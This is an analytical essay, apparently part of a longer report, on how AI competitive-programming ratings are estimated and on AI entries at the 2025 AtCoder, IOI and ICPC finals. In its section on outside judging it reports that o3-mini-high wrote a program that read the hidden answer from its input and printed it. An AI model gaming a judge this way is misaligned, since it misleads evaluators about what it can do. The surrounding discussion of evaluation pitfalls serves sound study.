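The questions also differed in what they accepted as proof. The 3985 question required an AI lab to announce and verify the rating. It did not specify whether anyone else had to check the rating, and it did not require the AI to enter a real contest. OpenAI could probably have met these requirements with another simulation like the one that produced o3's rating.

The question's threshold was also a fixed rating rather than the current leader's rating. *Congratulations* (warmingcium, 2025) reported that the contestant jiangly reached 4000 on 20 January 2025, so by the time Altman spoke, an AI rated 3990 would have resolved the question as yes while still behind the best human. If the leaders' ratings had fallen far enough, an AI could have passed every human competitor and the question would still have resolved as no.

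The question with rating ranges had looser terms. Its author accepted any reliable source, explained as "sources that seem to not be lying", and allowed models that the public could not use. This may be why traders gave a rating of 4000 or more a 72 per cent chance on a day when they gave the 3985 question, which had a lower bar but required verification, 68 per cent. The difference could also be noise, since so few people were betting.

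Vaguer wording had caused trouble before. The Manifold question for 2024, copied from one for 2023, was only whether DeepMind or anyone else would "provide evidence" of beating the best human competitors. Its description also repeated the claim that AlphaCode was as good as a median competitor, which many entrants would dispute. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of one user's markets, includes one where 31 traders bet on whether the 2023 question would be settled consistently with that claim, so they were forecasting how the question would be judged rather than how well an AI would program.

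Manifold had a question on whether AI would beat humans at the AtCoder finals on 16 July 2025. Four days before the contest, the probability stood at 25 per cent. This question was much narrower than whether AI was the world's best programmer, since one event on one day would settle it. But AI had to compete live against people who were trying to win, so a company could not succeed by choosing a favourable set of old contests.

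Of the popular questions, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* had the most careful conditions and the highest probability, at 84 per cent on 31 January 2025. The AI had to follow the contestants' time and submission rules, stay off the internet and have no access to the problems beforehand, but it could use unlimited computing power. Only the most recent IOI counted, but the conditions did not clearly require a live run, so a retrospective run on unseen problems might have qualified. A gold medal is also much easier to win than first place.

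Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* had the strictest terms. It required a fully automated agent that read problems from Codeforces and submitted its own solutions. Traders were forecasting the percentage of people whom the best qualifying agent would outrank, rather than the probability of a yes, and the result would be zero if no agent qualified. In July 2025 they put the figure for the end of that year at 45 per cent. OpenAI had already estimated that o3 outranked 99.8 per cent of competitors, so traders probably saw a large chance that nobody would enter a qualifying agent.

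One commenter on Manifold worried that models with nearly perfect scores on old problems often failed on new ones. The question's creator replied that ideally only real participation should count, not replays of past contests. The creator also capped spending at $80 per contest, to stop anyone from buying a high rating with the kind of mass computing that AlphaCode had used. o3's simulated rating would have been hard to achieve under that cap, because at 1,162 attempts per problem and an average of 8.5 problems per contest, $80 allows less than a cent per attempt.

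## What would show that an AI is the best competitive programmer

OpenAI's figures for o1 and o3 were estimated ratings, and under some of the forecasting questions, another estimate would have counted as proof that an AI had passed the best human. Such estimates depend heavily on the tester's choices, and the tester is often the company that built the model.

### How testers estimate a rating

*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The tester gives the model every problem from a finished contest and submits its programs to a judge. The tester then counts the accepted problems and the penalties, and works out where that result would have ranked among the human contestants. Finally, the tester finds the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish in that place.

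By the Elo formula, a person rated r_i has a certain chance of finishing ahead of a model rated r. Adding up these chances for everybody in the contest gives the expected number of people ahead of the model, so the tester looks for the r that satisfies

place − 1 = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i) / 400))

The sum falls as r rises, so a computer can find the answer by guessing a rating and moving up or down.

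Suppose a small contest ranks people as the ICPC does, by problems solved and then by penalty minutes.

| Person | Rating | Problems solved | Penalty minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2800 | 5 | 310 |
| B | 2400 | 4 | 160 |
| C | 2400 | 4 | 230 |
| D | 2000 | 3 | 150 |

The model solves three problems on the first attempt and a fourth on the third. The tester assumes that it took as long as a typical person, and credits it with solutions at minutes 10, 30, 50 and 70. Adding those times, plus 20 minutes for each of the two failed attempts, gives a penalty of 200, which puts the model third, behind A and B. Its estimated rating is the one at which two people would finish ahead of it on average. That rating is 2400, where the four people's chances of finishing ahead are 0.91, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.09, which add up to 2.

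Quan and colleagues estimate a rating from each contest separately and average the results. OpenAI instead chose the single rating that made o3's places in all its test contests most likely, and checked that the same calculation recovered the known ratings of human competitors.

Neither calculation works well for a model that finishes first. If the sum must equal the place minus one, a winner's sum must be zero, and no rating is high enough to produce that. The formula that Quan and colleagues print sets the sum equal to the place itself, which gives a winner a finite rating. In this example, however, that rating would be 2686, lower than the rating of person A, whom the model would have just beaten. The difference between the formulas hardly matters in the middle of a large field, but it matters a lot at the top, where a claim to first place depends on an accurate rating.

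*LiveCodeBench Pro* uses a different method, which ignores contest rankings. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating, set so that a person with the same rating has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The tester looks for the model rating that best explains which problems the model solved and which it failed, after allowing for a prior guess. This corrects for difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75 per cent of the problems on one topic and 37 per cent on another, but was rated 1923 on the first and 2495 on the second because the second set was much harder. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) still uses this method. The method ignores how long a model takes, so it estimates which problems the model can solve, not whether it would win a contest.

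### What distorts the estimate

Small changes to the rules would have given the model in the example very different ratings. If the tester had allowed only one attempt per problem, the model would have solved three problems, finished fourth and received a rating of 2114. If the tester had kept the extra attempts but treated every program as submitted in the first minute, it would have finished second, with a rating of 2686. In a real contest with hundreds of entrants, moving one place changes a rating by far fewer points, but a rule change can also move a model by many places.

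A model's rating can change by hundreds of points depending on the test conditions. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini's rating on its medium setting rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini, with several attempts and the ability to run code. *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes the remaining gap of about 400 points mainly to running code, which lets a model catch compilation errors and compare a fast program with a slow, reliable one. Some of the gap may instead come from a difference in settings, because o4-mini scored 323 points higher on its high setting than on medium under the same restrictions.

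Quan and colleagues allowed eight attempts and counted penalties for the failed ones, but assumed that the model submitted everything within the first minute. *LiveCodeBench Pro* estimates that ignoring typing time in this way adds 200 to 300 points. The advantage is fair if the system really does answer within a minute, since speed is part of the contest. A system that writes a thousand programs and then chooses between them would need enough computers to do all of this in that time.

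If a model's training data contains the test problems or their solutions, its rating can rise without any gain in ability. This is called contamination. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on Codeforces problems released after 2022. A company can search its training data for the test problems, as OpenAI did for o3, but outsiders usually can't check the result. A model that can search the web might also find a published solution during the test.

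Falling scores on new problems may have causes other than contamination. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that on recent contests, o4-mini-high's score fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by nearly 600 points. The paper suggests this happened because problem setters had begun to choose tasks that AI was bad at, to deter cheating.

Luck also matters when there are few contests. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, and that averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50. o3's rating came from 12 contests, so the same variation would leave an uncertainty of roughly 90 to 140 points. A strong model's rating may vary less, because one extra problem changes it less. But only 236 points separated first from second on the Codeforces list of September 2024,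 so an estimate from a dozen contests could easily get the order wrong.

The choice of contests matters too. OpenAI left out one contest because it included an interactive problem, which requires the program to exchange messages with the judge and was inconvenient to grade. *LiveCodeBench Pro* later found that AI models were particularly weak on interactive problems, with o4-mini-high's rating falling to around 1500. Omitting one contest in thirteen could not have changed o3's rating much, but leaving out problems that are inconvenient to grade would probably inflate most models' ratings.

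Weak tests are another source of error. Quan and colleagues note that programs that pass every test in CodeContests, the public collection DeepMind assembled for AlphaCode, can still be wrong about 4 per cent of the time and too slow about 42 per cent of the time. To avoid this, they had a bot submit each model's programs directly to Codeforces.

### Why an AI has no official rating

Entering real rounds would remove most of these problems, but Codeforces does not allow it. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024) announced the ban on 14 September, two days after OpenAI unveiled o1. People may use AI to translate a problem or complete minor bits of code, but they may not ask it to solve the problem or fix a program that the judge has rejected. MikeMirzayanov explained that the rule covers both registered contestants and those who take part in a rated round out of competition.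 Unless Codeforces makes an exception, an AI can earn an official rating only by breaking the rules.

Testers use old contests because they remain open to AI. *Solvita* (2026), which describes an AI system for contest problems, calculates a rating much as Quan and colleagues do and states that the rating is not official.

Codeforces's ban on AI has not kept it out of the human results. A reply under the announcement conceded that the site could not strictly enforce all its rules online. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), an analysis of 10,419 Codeforces users, treats the site as having no enforced restriction on AI. Secret AI use can also lower the ratings estimated for AI models. If somebody rated 1500 secretly uses AI in one round and finishes near the top, a model tested on that round drops a place and its estimated rating falls. If the same person cheats in every round, their rating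 soon rises to match their results and the error mostly disappears.

The rules of AtCoder (2024) ban generative AI during its Beginner and Regular contests, but not during its Grand or Heuristic contests. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* explains that the company planned to fill the Grand Contests with problems AI could not solve. This preserves a human leaderboard for as long as such problems exist. But if setters choose problems because current models fail them, a model's bad result is partly due to that selection.

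### Tests on old problems

Tests by outsiders in 2025 and 2026 gave very different impressions of how good the models were. *LiveCodeBench Pro* contained 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and related contests up to 25 April 2025. The team collected the problems as they appeared in live contests, before anyone had published solutions. It classed problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard.

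With a single attempt at each problem and no tools, the best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83 per cent of the easy problems, about half the medium ones and none of the hard ones, for a rating of 2116. No other model solved a hard problem either, and o4-mini still solved none when given ten attempts. Olympiad medalists compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code.

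Test conditions could explain much of the difference between the score of zero and o3's result in OpenAI's own test, where it had solved a problem rated 3400. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, that test included 22 problems rated above 3000. o3 solved three of them, but only 3 to 12 per cent of its attempts on those three were correct. With a single attempt at each of the 22 problems, o3 would have scored zero about three times in four.

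Later models did better. Pan and colleagues report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 5.9 per cent of the hard problems. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led a public listing of *LiveCodeBench Pro* scores with a rating of 2887. That is 771 points above the best model of June 2025 but about 900 points below Benq, who led the Codeforces list in the snapshot described earlier with a rating of 3792.

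*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses 403 problems to compare models with contestants at school olympiads, instead of relying on Codeforces ratings. According to its summary for a 2026 conference, it scored 34 models using the official tests and partial credit, then compared them with the contestants' real results. A percentile among known contestants is easier to interpret than an inferred rating. Even the best models fell short of the top pupils, and first place would still not show how a model compares with the adults at the top of Codeforces.

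Models do better when the standard is easier, such as winning a medal at the IOI. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), which appeared in the same month as *LiveCodeBench Pro*, compared models with the medal cut-offs of past IOIs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached bronze level in five of them and silver in one. This is compatible with the *LiveCodeBench Pro* result, because a contestant can win a medal without solving the hardest problems. Models are also more likely to have seen solutions to old olympiads than to new ones.

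### One attempt at an Olympiad task

In October 2026, GPT-5.5, a much newer model, did worse than the average school pupil on two olympiad tasks. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, tested it on one task each from the 2022, 2024 and 2025 IOIs. For each task, they had GPT-5.5 write nine versions of the prompt, each in a style they had described, and ran each version nine times, which gave 81 scores per task.

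| IOI task | GPT-5.5, average score | Average contestant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prisoner Challenge (2022) | 67.0 | 38.4 |
| Message (2024) | 30.9 | 37 to 38 |
| Migrations (2025) | 24.9 | 37 to 38 |

GPT-5.5 had to answer in a single attempt, at a medium reasoning setting and without feedback. The human contestants competed under the usual IOI rules, so they could make up to 50 submissions per task and see their subtask results after each one.

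These differences can outweigh two years of progress. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit 10,000 programs in 2024, the model scored 79.64 on the task Message, more than twice GPT-5.5's average. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (October 2026) describes a system that had GPT-5.6 solve, review and check its work over several sessions. The system reached the gold cut-off on the 2026 IOI, but GPT-5.6 is newer than GPT-5.5, so the working method may not explain the whole result.

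The wording of the prompt also affected scores. On Prisoner Challenge, the average ranged from 57.7 to 79.4 across the nine versions of the prompt. GPT-5.5 scored highest when told that it was competing against other solvers, with an average slightly above the gold medalists' 77.3. A tester who tried all nine versions and published only the best result would have reported gold-level performance on that task.

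Alarifi and Alam also point out that the scores fell with each newer task. All three tasks are older than GPT-5.5's knowledge cutoff, and solutions to the oldest had been online the longest. Contamination is therefore a plausible explanation, but three tasks are too few to confirm it.

### Tests for the claim

A more convincing test would start with a live run on unseen problems, which rules out contamination. If the company announces its entry beforehand, it also can't hide a bad result or pick the best of several contests. But a final happens once and has perhaps five to twelve problems, so luck affects the result more than it would if a tester ran the model on 50 old contests and averaged the scores. A retrospective run on new problems is nearly as good as a live one if the tester fixes the model, the rules and the list of contests in advance. Outsiders then have to trust that the tester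 did so, which is hard when the company has a lot to gain from the claim.

The AI should have the same time limit, number of submissions and internet access as the human contestants. Otherwise their results may not be comparable, as the scores on Message suggest. But identical rules can affect people and machines differently. In the ICPC, three people have to share one keyboard, which doesn't slow an AI. A large model runs in a data centre, so a strict internet ban would prevent it from taking part. Organisers could allow the connection and forbid web searches, but they would need a way to check that the model made none.

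The human field should be as strong as possible. The age and eligibility rules of the IOI and the ICPC exclude many of the best competitors. Codeforces has a deeper field, but nobody supervises its contestants. AtCoder's algorithm final looks like the best compromise, since 12 people who qualified through their results compete in one room. The winner of any final can fairly be called its champion even if a strong rival stayed at home, but the rival's absence weakens the case for calling the winner the best in the world.

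One win could be luck. If an AI competes against 12 finalists who are exactly as good as it is, it has a one in 13 chance of finishing first and a one in 169 chance of doing so twice in a row. If AI companies made 12 separate entries of this kind in a year, the chance of at least one win would be about 62 per cent, even though no system was better than the human finalists. Repeated wins by the same system would be much stronger evidence, but most finals take place once a year, and the company has usually replaced the model by the next one. Two wins by different models show that the company's methods are reliable, and it seems reasonable to count them if the claim is only about those methods.

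For the broadest form of the claim to hold, an AI must also win in both algorithm and heuristic contests, because a system could be superb at finding exact solutions and poor at improving approximate ones. This standard is stricter than the one applied to people, who rarely lead in both. The rankings in Altman's forecast seem to have come from Codeforces, so that narrower claim would be true if an AI led in algorithm contests alone.

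Companies should disclose how much computing power the system used and how people helped it. Engineers designed o1-ioi's submission strategy before the 2024 IOI. If an engineer had instead read the problems during the contest and suggested an approach, the entry would have been a team of people and machines. Companies may object that these details are trade secrets and that the judge only checks whether a program passes. The judge's verdict does settle who won, but without disclosure nobody outside the company can tell whether the model or its engineers deserve the credit.

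Finally, someone other than the company should judge the results. Pan and colleagues warn that, without an agreed procedure, companies can report scores obtained under favourable conditions. *LiveCodeBench Pro* also reports that, on one interactive problem, o3-mini-high wrote a program that looked for the hidden answer in its input, where some judging systems place it in a special mode, and printed it. A careless private test could have counted that as a success. Outside judges can verify the programs they receive and the time of each submission, but they can't see what is happening in a data centre.

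### A thousand attempts against one person

Equal resources is the hardest of these conditions to apply. An AI company can run hundreds of processors at once, each working on a separate attempt, and then select the best program. Competitors disagree about whether it makes sense to compare such a system with one person.

The case against counting parallel attempts as the work of one contestant is that individual contests ban teamwork. A thousand people who attempted a problem separately and submitted the best of their programs would not be an individual entrant, however well they chose. Making many attempts can also compensate for a lack of insight, as AlphaCode's million programs per problem did. Working in parallel also largely removes the time limit. If each of o3's 1,162 attempts at a problem had taken five minutes, making them one after another would have taken about 97 hours. OpenAI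 acknowledged that parallel thinking gave its models "an innate advantage over humans", which is why it used human solving times in its main estimate.

The argument for counting an AI's result regardless of how much computing it used starts with the contest rules, which limit time and submissions but not a contestant's number of neurons or years of training. Also, no natural unit of AI corresponds to one person, since one large model might use more computing on a single attempt than a small one uses on a thousand. A limit on processors would have to change with every new chip, and a limit on cost would become easier to meet each year as prices fell.

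Extra attempts also help less than they seem to. Of the 29 problems o3 failed to solve in OpenAI's 102-problem test, 23 had no correct solution among its 1,162 attempts. Running more copies of o3 would probably have done little for many of those 23, because it was missing a necessary idea rather than getting unlucky.

The submission limit seems to be the best basis for deciding whether an ensemble's win counts. An ensemble that writes a thousand programs but may submit only a few still has to recognise a good one, as a person does, whereas submitting all thousand leaves that work to the judge. If an ensemble with limited submissions wins under the contest's rules, it has fairly beaten everybody there. Its win would not show that a single copy of the model reasons better than the human champion, and a company that wants to claim this should enter a single copy.

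### Whose recognition would count

An AI could be the best without anyone outside its company knowing. If OpenAI had built such a model in 2025 and never entered it in a contest, Altman's forecast would have been right and nobody could have confirmed it. The public could also believe an AI is the best when it isn't, if the claim rests on a simulation that favors the AI.

Contest organisers are the best source on how an AI performed, because they hold the programs, the times and the full standings. They may still be unwilling to award it a title. An AI usually takes part as an exhibition entry, attempting the same problems but staying out of the official ranking, so an organiser can confirm that it would have come first and still give the trophy to a person.

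Beaten rivals can explain what the standings don't show, such as which problems needed a new idea and which mainly rewarded fast typing. They also have a strong incentive to make excuses, so an admission of defeat from a leading competitor would be unusually persuasive. Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 37 contestants, coaches, problem setters and platform staff, note that many people question the validity of AI ratings. They quote Saining Xie, who helped lead *LiveCodeBench Pro*, as saying that "the AlphaGo moment for AI programming has not yet arrived". AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in a public five-game match in 2016. Lee accepted the defeat, and the result didn't depend on an estimated rating.

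Forecasting sites offer a weaker kind of recognition. Their resolution criteria are useful because they predate the result, which makes it harder for either side to change its standards afterwards. But if the criteria accept a company's own announcement, a "yes" resolution is no better evidence than the announcement. The same is true of a news story that repeats a company's figures. A reporter adds evidence only by watching the contest, checking the standings or interviewing the contestants who lost.

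## AI in the AtCoder, IOI and ICPC finals of 2025

OpenAI ran its systems live at three major finals in the summer of 2025. It came second in AtCoder's heuristic final in July. At the IOI, which ended in early August, its score would have put it sixth. In September it solved all twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals, where a Google system solved ten. The organisers watched some of these entries closely and others hardly at all.

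### Second place in the heuristic final

AtCoder announced a "Humans vs AI" exhibition match as part of its heuristic final on 16 July, with OpenAI as both sponsor and opponent. A commenter on the announcement (AtCoder, 2025) asked whether OpenAI would bring a publicly available model or the internal "top 50" model that Altman had mentioned in Tokyo. OpenAI didn't say, but heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the entry as a specially adapted model comparable to o3.

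The AtCoder final lasted ten hours and had one problem, Group Commands and Wall Planning. A program must move each robot on a grid to its target square, using as few commands as possible. Each command moves either a single robot or a whole group by one square, and any robot blocked by a wall stays put. Before the first move, the program chooses the groups and may add walls.

Suppose one robot has to go five squares to the right and another, in a different row, has to go three. Moving them separately takes eight commands. If the program puts them in one group and builds a wall just past the second robot's target, five commands are enough, because the second robot stops at the wall while the first keeps going. With many robots, a wall that helps one may block another. There are far too many combinations of walls, groups and moves to try them all, and the program had two seconds to find a good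 one.

The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) let entrants resubmit without penalty but required them to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which allows about 120 submissions in ten hours. Without the wait, an entrant could submit hundreds of slightly different programs and keep whichever scored best, and an AI that writes a new version in seconds would gain the most. AtCoder also ran a separate system test for the final ranking, so a program tuned to the tests used during the contest might not keep its place.

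According to heise online, all contestants used identical hardware provided by AtCoder. This made the comparison between the submitted programs fair, since a faster machine can try more plans in two seconds. The identical hardware almost certainly did not include the computers that ran OpenAI's model, and nobody has published how much computing the model used over the ten hours.

Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish competitor known as Psyho who had once worked at OpenAI, won with 1,812,272,558,909 points. OpenAI's model came second with 1,654,675,725,406, so Dębiak's score was 9.5 per cent higher. The scores are this large only because of the scoring formula.

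The match was closer than the final margin suggests. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked entirely on its own, started strongly, briefly lost the lead and caught up again before Dębiak overtook it near the end. The last hours of a ten-hour contest should favour a machine most, because people are tired by then, and Dębiak had apparently hardly slept during several competitions over three days. He wrote afterwards that humanity had won "(for now)".

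Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals* reports that Yoichi Iwata, an administrator at AtCoder, thought the model excelled at raw optimisation but lagged behind people in creative heuristics. In the robot problem, raw optimisation would include making the search loop faster, so that it tests more small changes to the walls and groups in two seconds. A creative heuristic might be a different way to organise the robots' routes. An entrant who finds one can beat a rival whose program searches faster among worse plans.

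OpenAI said that no AI had previously reached the top three in a major programming or mathematics contest. The result was good evidence that a model could work for ten hours without help and compete with some of the best heuristic programmers in the world. It was weaker evidence of a ranking because the contest had only one problem, and the model did not win.

### No AI in the algorithm final

AtCoder held its algorithm final the next day, with five problems in five hours. OpenAI sponsored that contest too, but neither AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025) nor the announcement by AtCoder (2025) mentions a match against an AI. People outside the final could try the same problems in an open mirror contest, where AtCoder didn't restrict AI. But AtCoder hid that contest's standings, so a company could have tested a model there without the public finding out how it did.

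OpenAI may have competed only in the heuristic division in 2025 because it expected to do badly in the algorithm division. *LiveCodeBench Pro* had reported a month earlier that no model solved any of its hard algorithm problems, and AtCoder's finals consist mostly of hard problems. A model that solves none of them scores zero, whereas even a mediocre program gets some points in a heuristic contest. But the organisers may have wanted to try including an AI in one division first, and AtCoder included one in the algorithm final of 2026.

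Whatever the reason, its absence left a large gap in the evidence from 2025. In the algorithm final, an AI could have faced some of the strongest individual competitors on the kind of problem used on Codeforces, from which Altman seems to have taken his rankings. The later IOI and ICPC finals didn't offer this, because the IOI admits only school pupils and the ICPC only university students.

### The online AI track at the IOI

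The IOI's organisers were still settling how AI companies would take part when the contest began in Sucre, Bolivia. According to minutes from the IOI (2025), its president, Sun Teck Tan, told the governing committee about the plan at its first meeting there. The plan had come out of sponsorship talks, no company had yet signed an agreement, and only the company coming to Bolivia had a protocol to follow. Some committee members were unhappy and told Tan that letting an AI compete at the same time as the pupils was very different from testing it on the problems afterwards.

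The committee distinguished between on-site and online entries. One company took part on site, where staff could check that its system had no internet access and no meaningful help from people. The others took part online. The committee had first heard of two online entrants, but Tan later told the national delegations that there were four, according to IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025). The online entrants were due to start one hour after the contestants each day.

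OpenAI competed in the online track. Blockchain.News (2025) reports that OpenAI's system received the problems and submitted its programs through an API, an interface that lets programs communicate with each other. The IOI's technical committee had added the API to the judge for AI entrants, so the judge could hold them to the same time and submission limits as the pupils and score their programs in the same way.

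The committee could not confirm who or what had written the online entrants' solutions, and it described online participation as verified "only by the honour system". Its draft rules required these entrants to say that their participation was "not verified or supervised in any way with regards to human interaction". It also asked all the companies to disclose any human involvement in as much detail as possible, so that it could design better rules for later years.

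At the 2025 IOI, OpenAI's system scored well above the gold cut-off and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, which put it in the 98th percentile. A year earlier, o1-ioi had been in the 49th. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) explains that this time OpenAI used several general reasoning models and trained none of them for the contest. The best of them had just achieved a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it without modification.

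The harness had also become much simpler. The team used another model and a basic rule of thumb, instead of the hand-built procedure of 2024, to pick the best of the general models' programs. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that within a year the model itself might do better than any harness the team could design.

These changes make the result better evidence about programming ability than the 2024 result, because less of the credit belongs to engineers who prepared for this particular contest. But an ensemble with a selector is still different from a single attempt by a single model. The newer GPT-5.5 later did badly on one of the six problems, Migrations, with a single attempt.

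The lack of supervision is harder to weigh. A secret helper would have had to solve parts of very hard problems within the same five hours to lift the system to sixth place. OpenAI employs people who could do this, but nobody has produced evidence that it happened. OpenAI would also have taken a large risk for a modest gain, since some students still scored higher. It seems reasonable to believe the score but give it less weight than a supervised one.

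The arguments in Sucre were mostly about secrecy and money. Tan had already named OpenAI as a new sponsor of the IOI. The treasurer, Eljakim Schrijvers, told the committee that AI companies' payments for taking part were "substantial", but that the amounts were part of private agreements. Delegates from Mexico and Canada asked for the figures and didn't get them. Tan apologised for not informing the delegations, and in a straw poll a solid majority said they were "mostly okay" with that year's plan.

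Organisers also worried that AI would overshadow the students. Ben Burton, a former president of the IOI, hoped that AI would not "chew up the headlines", and the committee made the companies wait a week after the closing ceremony before announcing their results. OpenAI posted about its results on 11 August, two days after the wait ended. Under the draft rules, companies were also not supposed to mention one another in their announcements. OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu did not name a rival, but she said that the company's system had outscored every other AI entrant.

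In another straw poll later that week, delegates voted 32 to 1 in favour of holding AI competitions in future, and many wanted them held only on site. To rule out human help and leaked tasks, the IOI's scientific committee later recommended that the organisation officially accept only on-site AI results, which would have excluded OpenAI's sixth place.

### Twelve out of twelve at the ICPC

The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September, with 139 university teams. VentureBeat (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it competed in an on-site AI track, with the same problem PDF and the same five hours as the students. Its programs went to the judge at the same time as the students'. Ahmed El-Kishky, who led the research, said in an interview that a small team travelled to Baku and spent long nights on a dry run a week before the contest (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained to Beat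 the World's Best Coders*).

GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model that was not publicly available wrote the programs. Both made several attempts at each problem, and the experimental model chose what to submit. OpenAI said it had not trained either model specifically for the ICPC or built a special harness. According to Willison (2025), El-Kishky later confirmed that the models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

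GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, each on the first submission. The experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission, though Crouse reports that it succeeded on its second attempt. Both counts would be right if GPT-5 made the first seven submissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) is consistent with this, as it reports that GPT-5 struggled with the problem before the experimental model solved it.

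Google took part remotely with an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes a group of agents, or copies of the model, that each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then improved it using the whole group's attempts. The system started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. St. Petersburg State University, the eventual winner, had solved four by minute 45.

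The table compares both systems with the four teams that won gold medals. The teams' figures come from the final scoreboard of the ICPC (2025), and Gemini's submission count comes from a comment on Codeforces.

| Entrant | Problems solved | Submissions | Total time in minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 12 | 20 | not stated |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 21 | 1,478 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 17 | 677 |
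| University of Tokyo | 10 | 11 | 1,116 |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 18 | 1,425 |
| Tsinghua University | 9 | 15 | 865 |

OpenAI's total time doesn't affect its place, since no team solved all twelve problems. Google's claim to second place among the teams depends on time, because Tokyo also solved ten. Lin and Cheng don't say whether the 677 minutes include penalties for failed submissions. If the total excludes them, seven failures would add at most 140 minutes. Counting from the students' start would add another 100, ten for each solved problem. Gemini would then have 917 minutes and still be ahead of Tokyo.

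The ICPC verified less than the headlines implied. According to Lin and Cheng, it confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not review the system, the processes or the underlying model. For the OpenAI entry, commenters under a post by the Codeforces user jonathanirvings quoted the ICPC's page. In those quotes, the ICPC referred to "ICPC oversight" and a special AI test environment added to the judge, and said that OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment".

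One commenter found that last phrase suspicious and thought OpenAI had secured better conditions than Google. The phrase probably means that OpenAI didn't have to run its system on a contestant's computer, which couldn't run a large model. Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human*, quotes an assurance that the hidden tests, time limits, memory limits and judging hardware were identical. Both can be true, because the phrase is about where OpenAI's system wrote its programs and the assurance is about how the judge tested them.

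### The problem that no team solved

Gemini solved Problem C of the ICPC finals, *Bride of Pipe Stream*, within half an hour, and OpenAI's system also solved it. In the problem, liquid flows downhill from a first station through a network of up to 10,000 stations and 20,000 ducts into up to three reservoirs. Each duct splits its liquid between destinations in fixed percentages. The program must choose whether to open each duct fully, partly or not at all so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible.

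If the reservoirs are the same size, the one that gets the smallest share of the flow fills last, so the program should make the smallest share as large as possible. It can't try every setting, because a duct can be open by any fraction.

Suppose one station has two ducts that feed two reservoirs. Duct X sends 80 per cent of its flow to the first reservoir and 20 per cent to the second, while duct Y sends 30 per cent to the first and 70 per cent to the second. Putting 40 per cent of the liquid through X and the rest through Y gives each reservoir half. With thousands of connected stations, nobody can find the right mixture by inspection.

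Gemini's solution first gives each reservoir a priority, with the priorities adding up to 1. It then looks for the setting that gives the highest total when each reservoir's share is multiplied by its priority. This is much easier than the original problem. A duct's value is the average value of the places it leads to, weighted by its percentages, and a station's value is that of its best duct. The program can calculate these values from the bottom of the network upwards, a method called dynamic programming. It never has to consider a partly open duct, because a mixture of two ducts can't be worth more than the better one.

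With priorities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example, X is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and Y is worth 0.38, so the best total is 0.68. With priorities of 0.2 and 0.8, the best total is 0.62. With equal priorities, both ducts are worth 0.5.

A weighted average of the shares can never be lower than the smallest share. The best total for any choice of priorities is therefore an upper limit on the answer, and the three limits in the example are 0.68, 0.62 and 0.5. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, guarantees that the lowest possible limit is the answer itself:

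max over settings of min(f_1, f_2, f_3) = min over priorities of max over settings of (p_1 f_1 + p_2 f_2 + p_3 f_3)

Here f_i is the share that reaches reservoir i, and p_i is that reservoir's priority. The theorem applies because any mixture of two settings is also a possible setting.

The program now only has to find the best priorities. With three reservoirs, it has to choose two numbers, since the third follows from them. The limit is a bowl-shaped function of these numbers, with no false low points, so a ternary search can find the bottom. The search compares the function at two points inside a range, discards the part of the range beyond the higher point and repeats. Gemini put one such search inside another. Forty rounds of each would require 6,400 passes over the network, or about 128 million duct calculations, which a fast program can do in about a second.

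Strong competitors know each of these methods, and the hard part is seeing that they fit together here. Only four of the 139 teams submitted anything for Problem C, once each, and all four failed. The scoreboard doesn't show how many others worked on it. Teams have one computer and eleven other problems, so they have good reason to avoid a problem that nobody else is solving. The fact that no team solved it therefore partly reflects their choices about which problems to attempt, which an AI doesn't have to make because it can work on all twelve at once.

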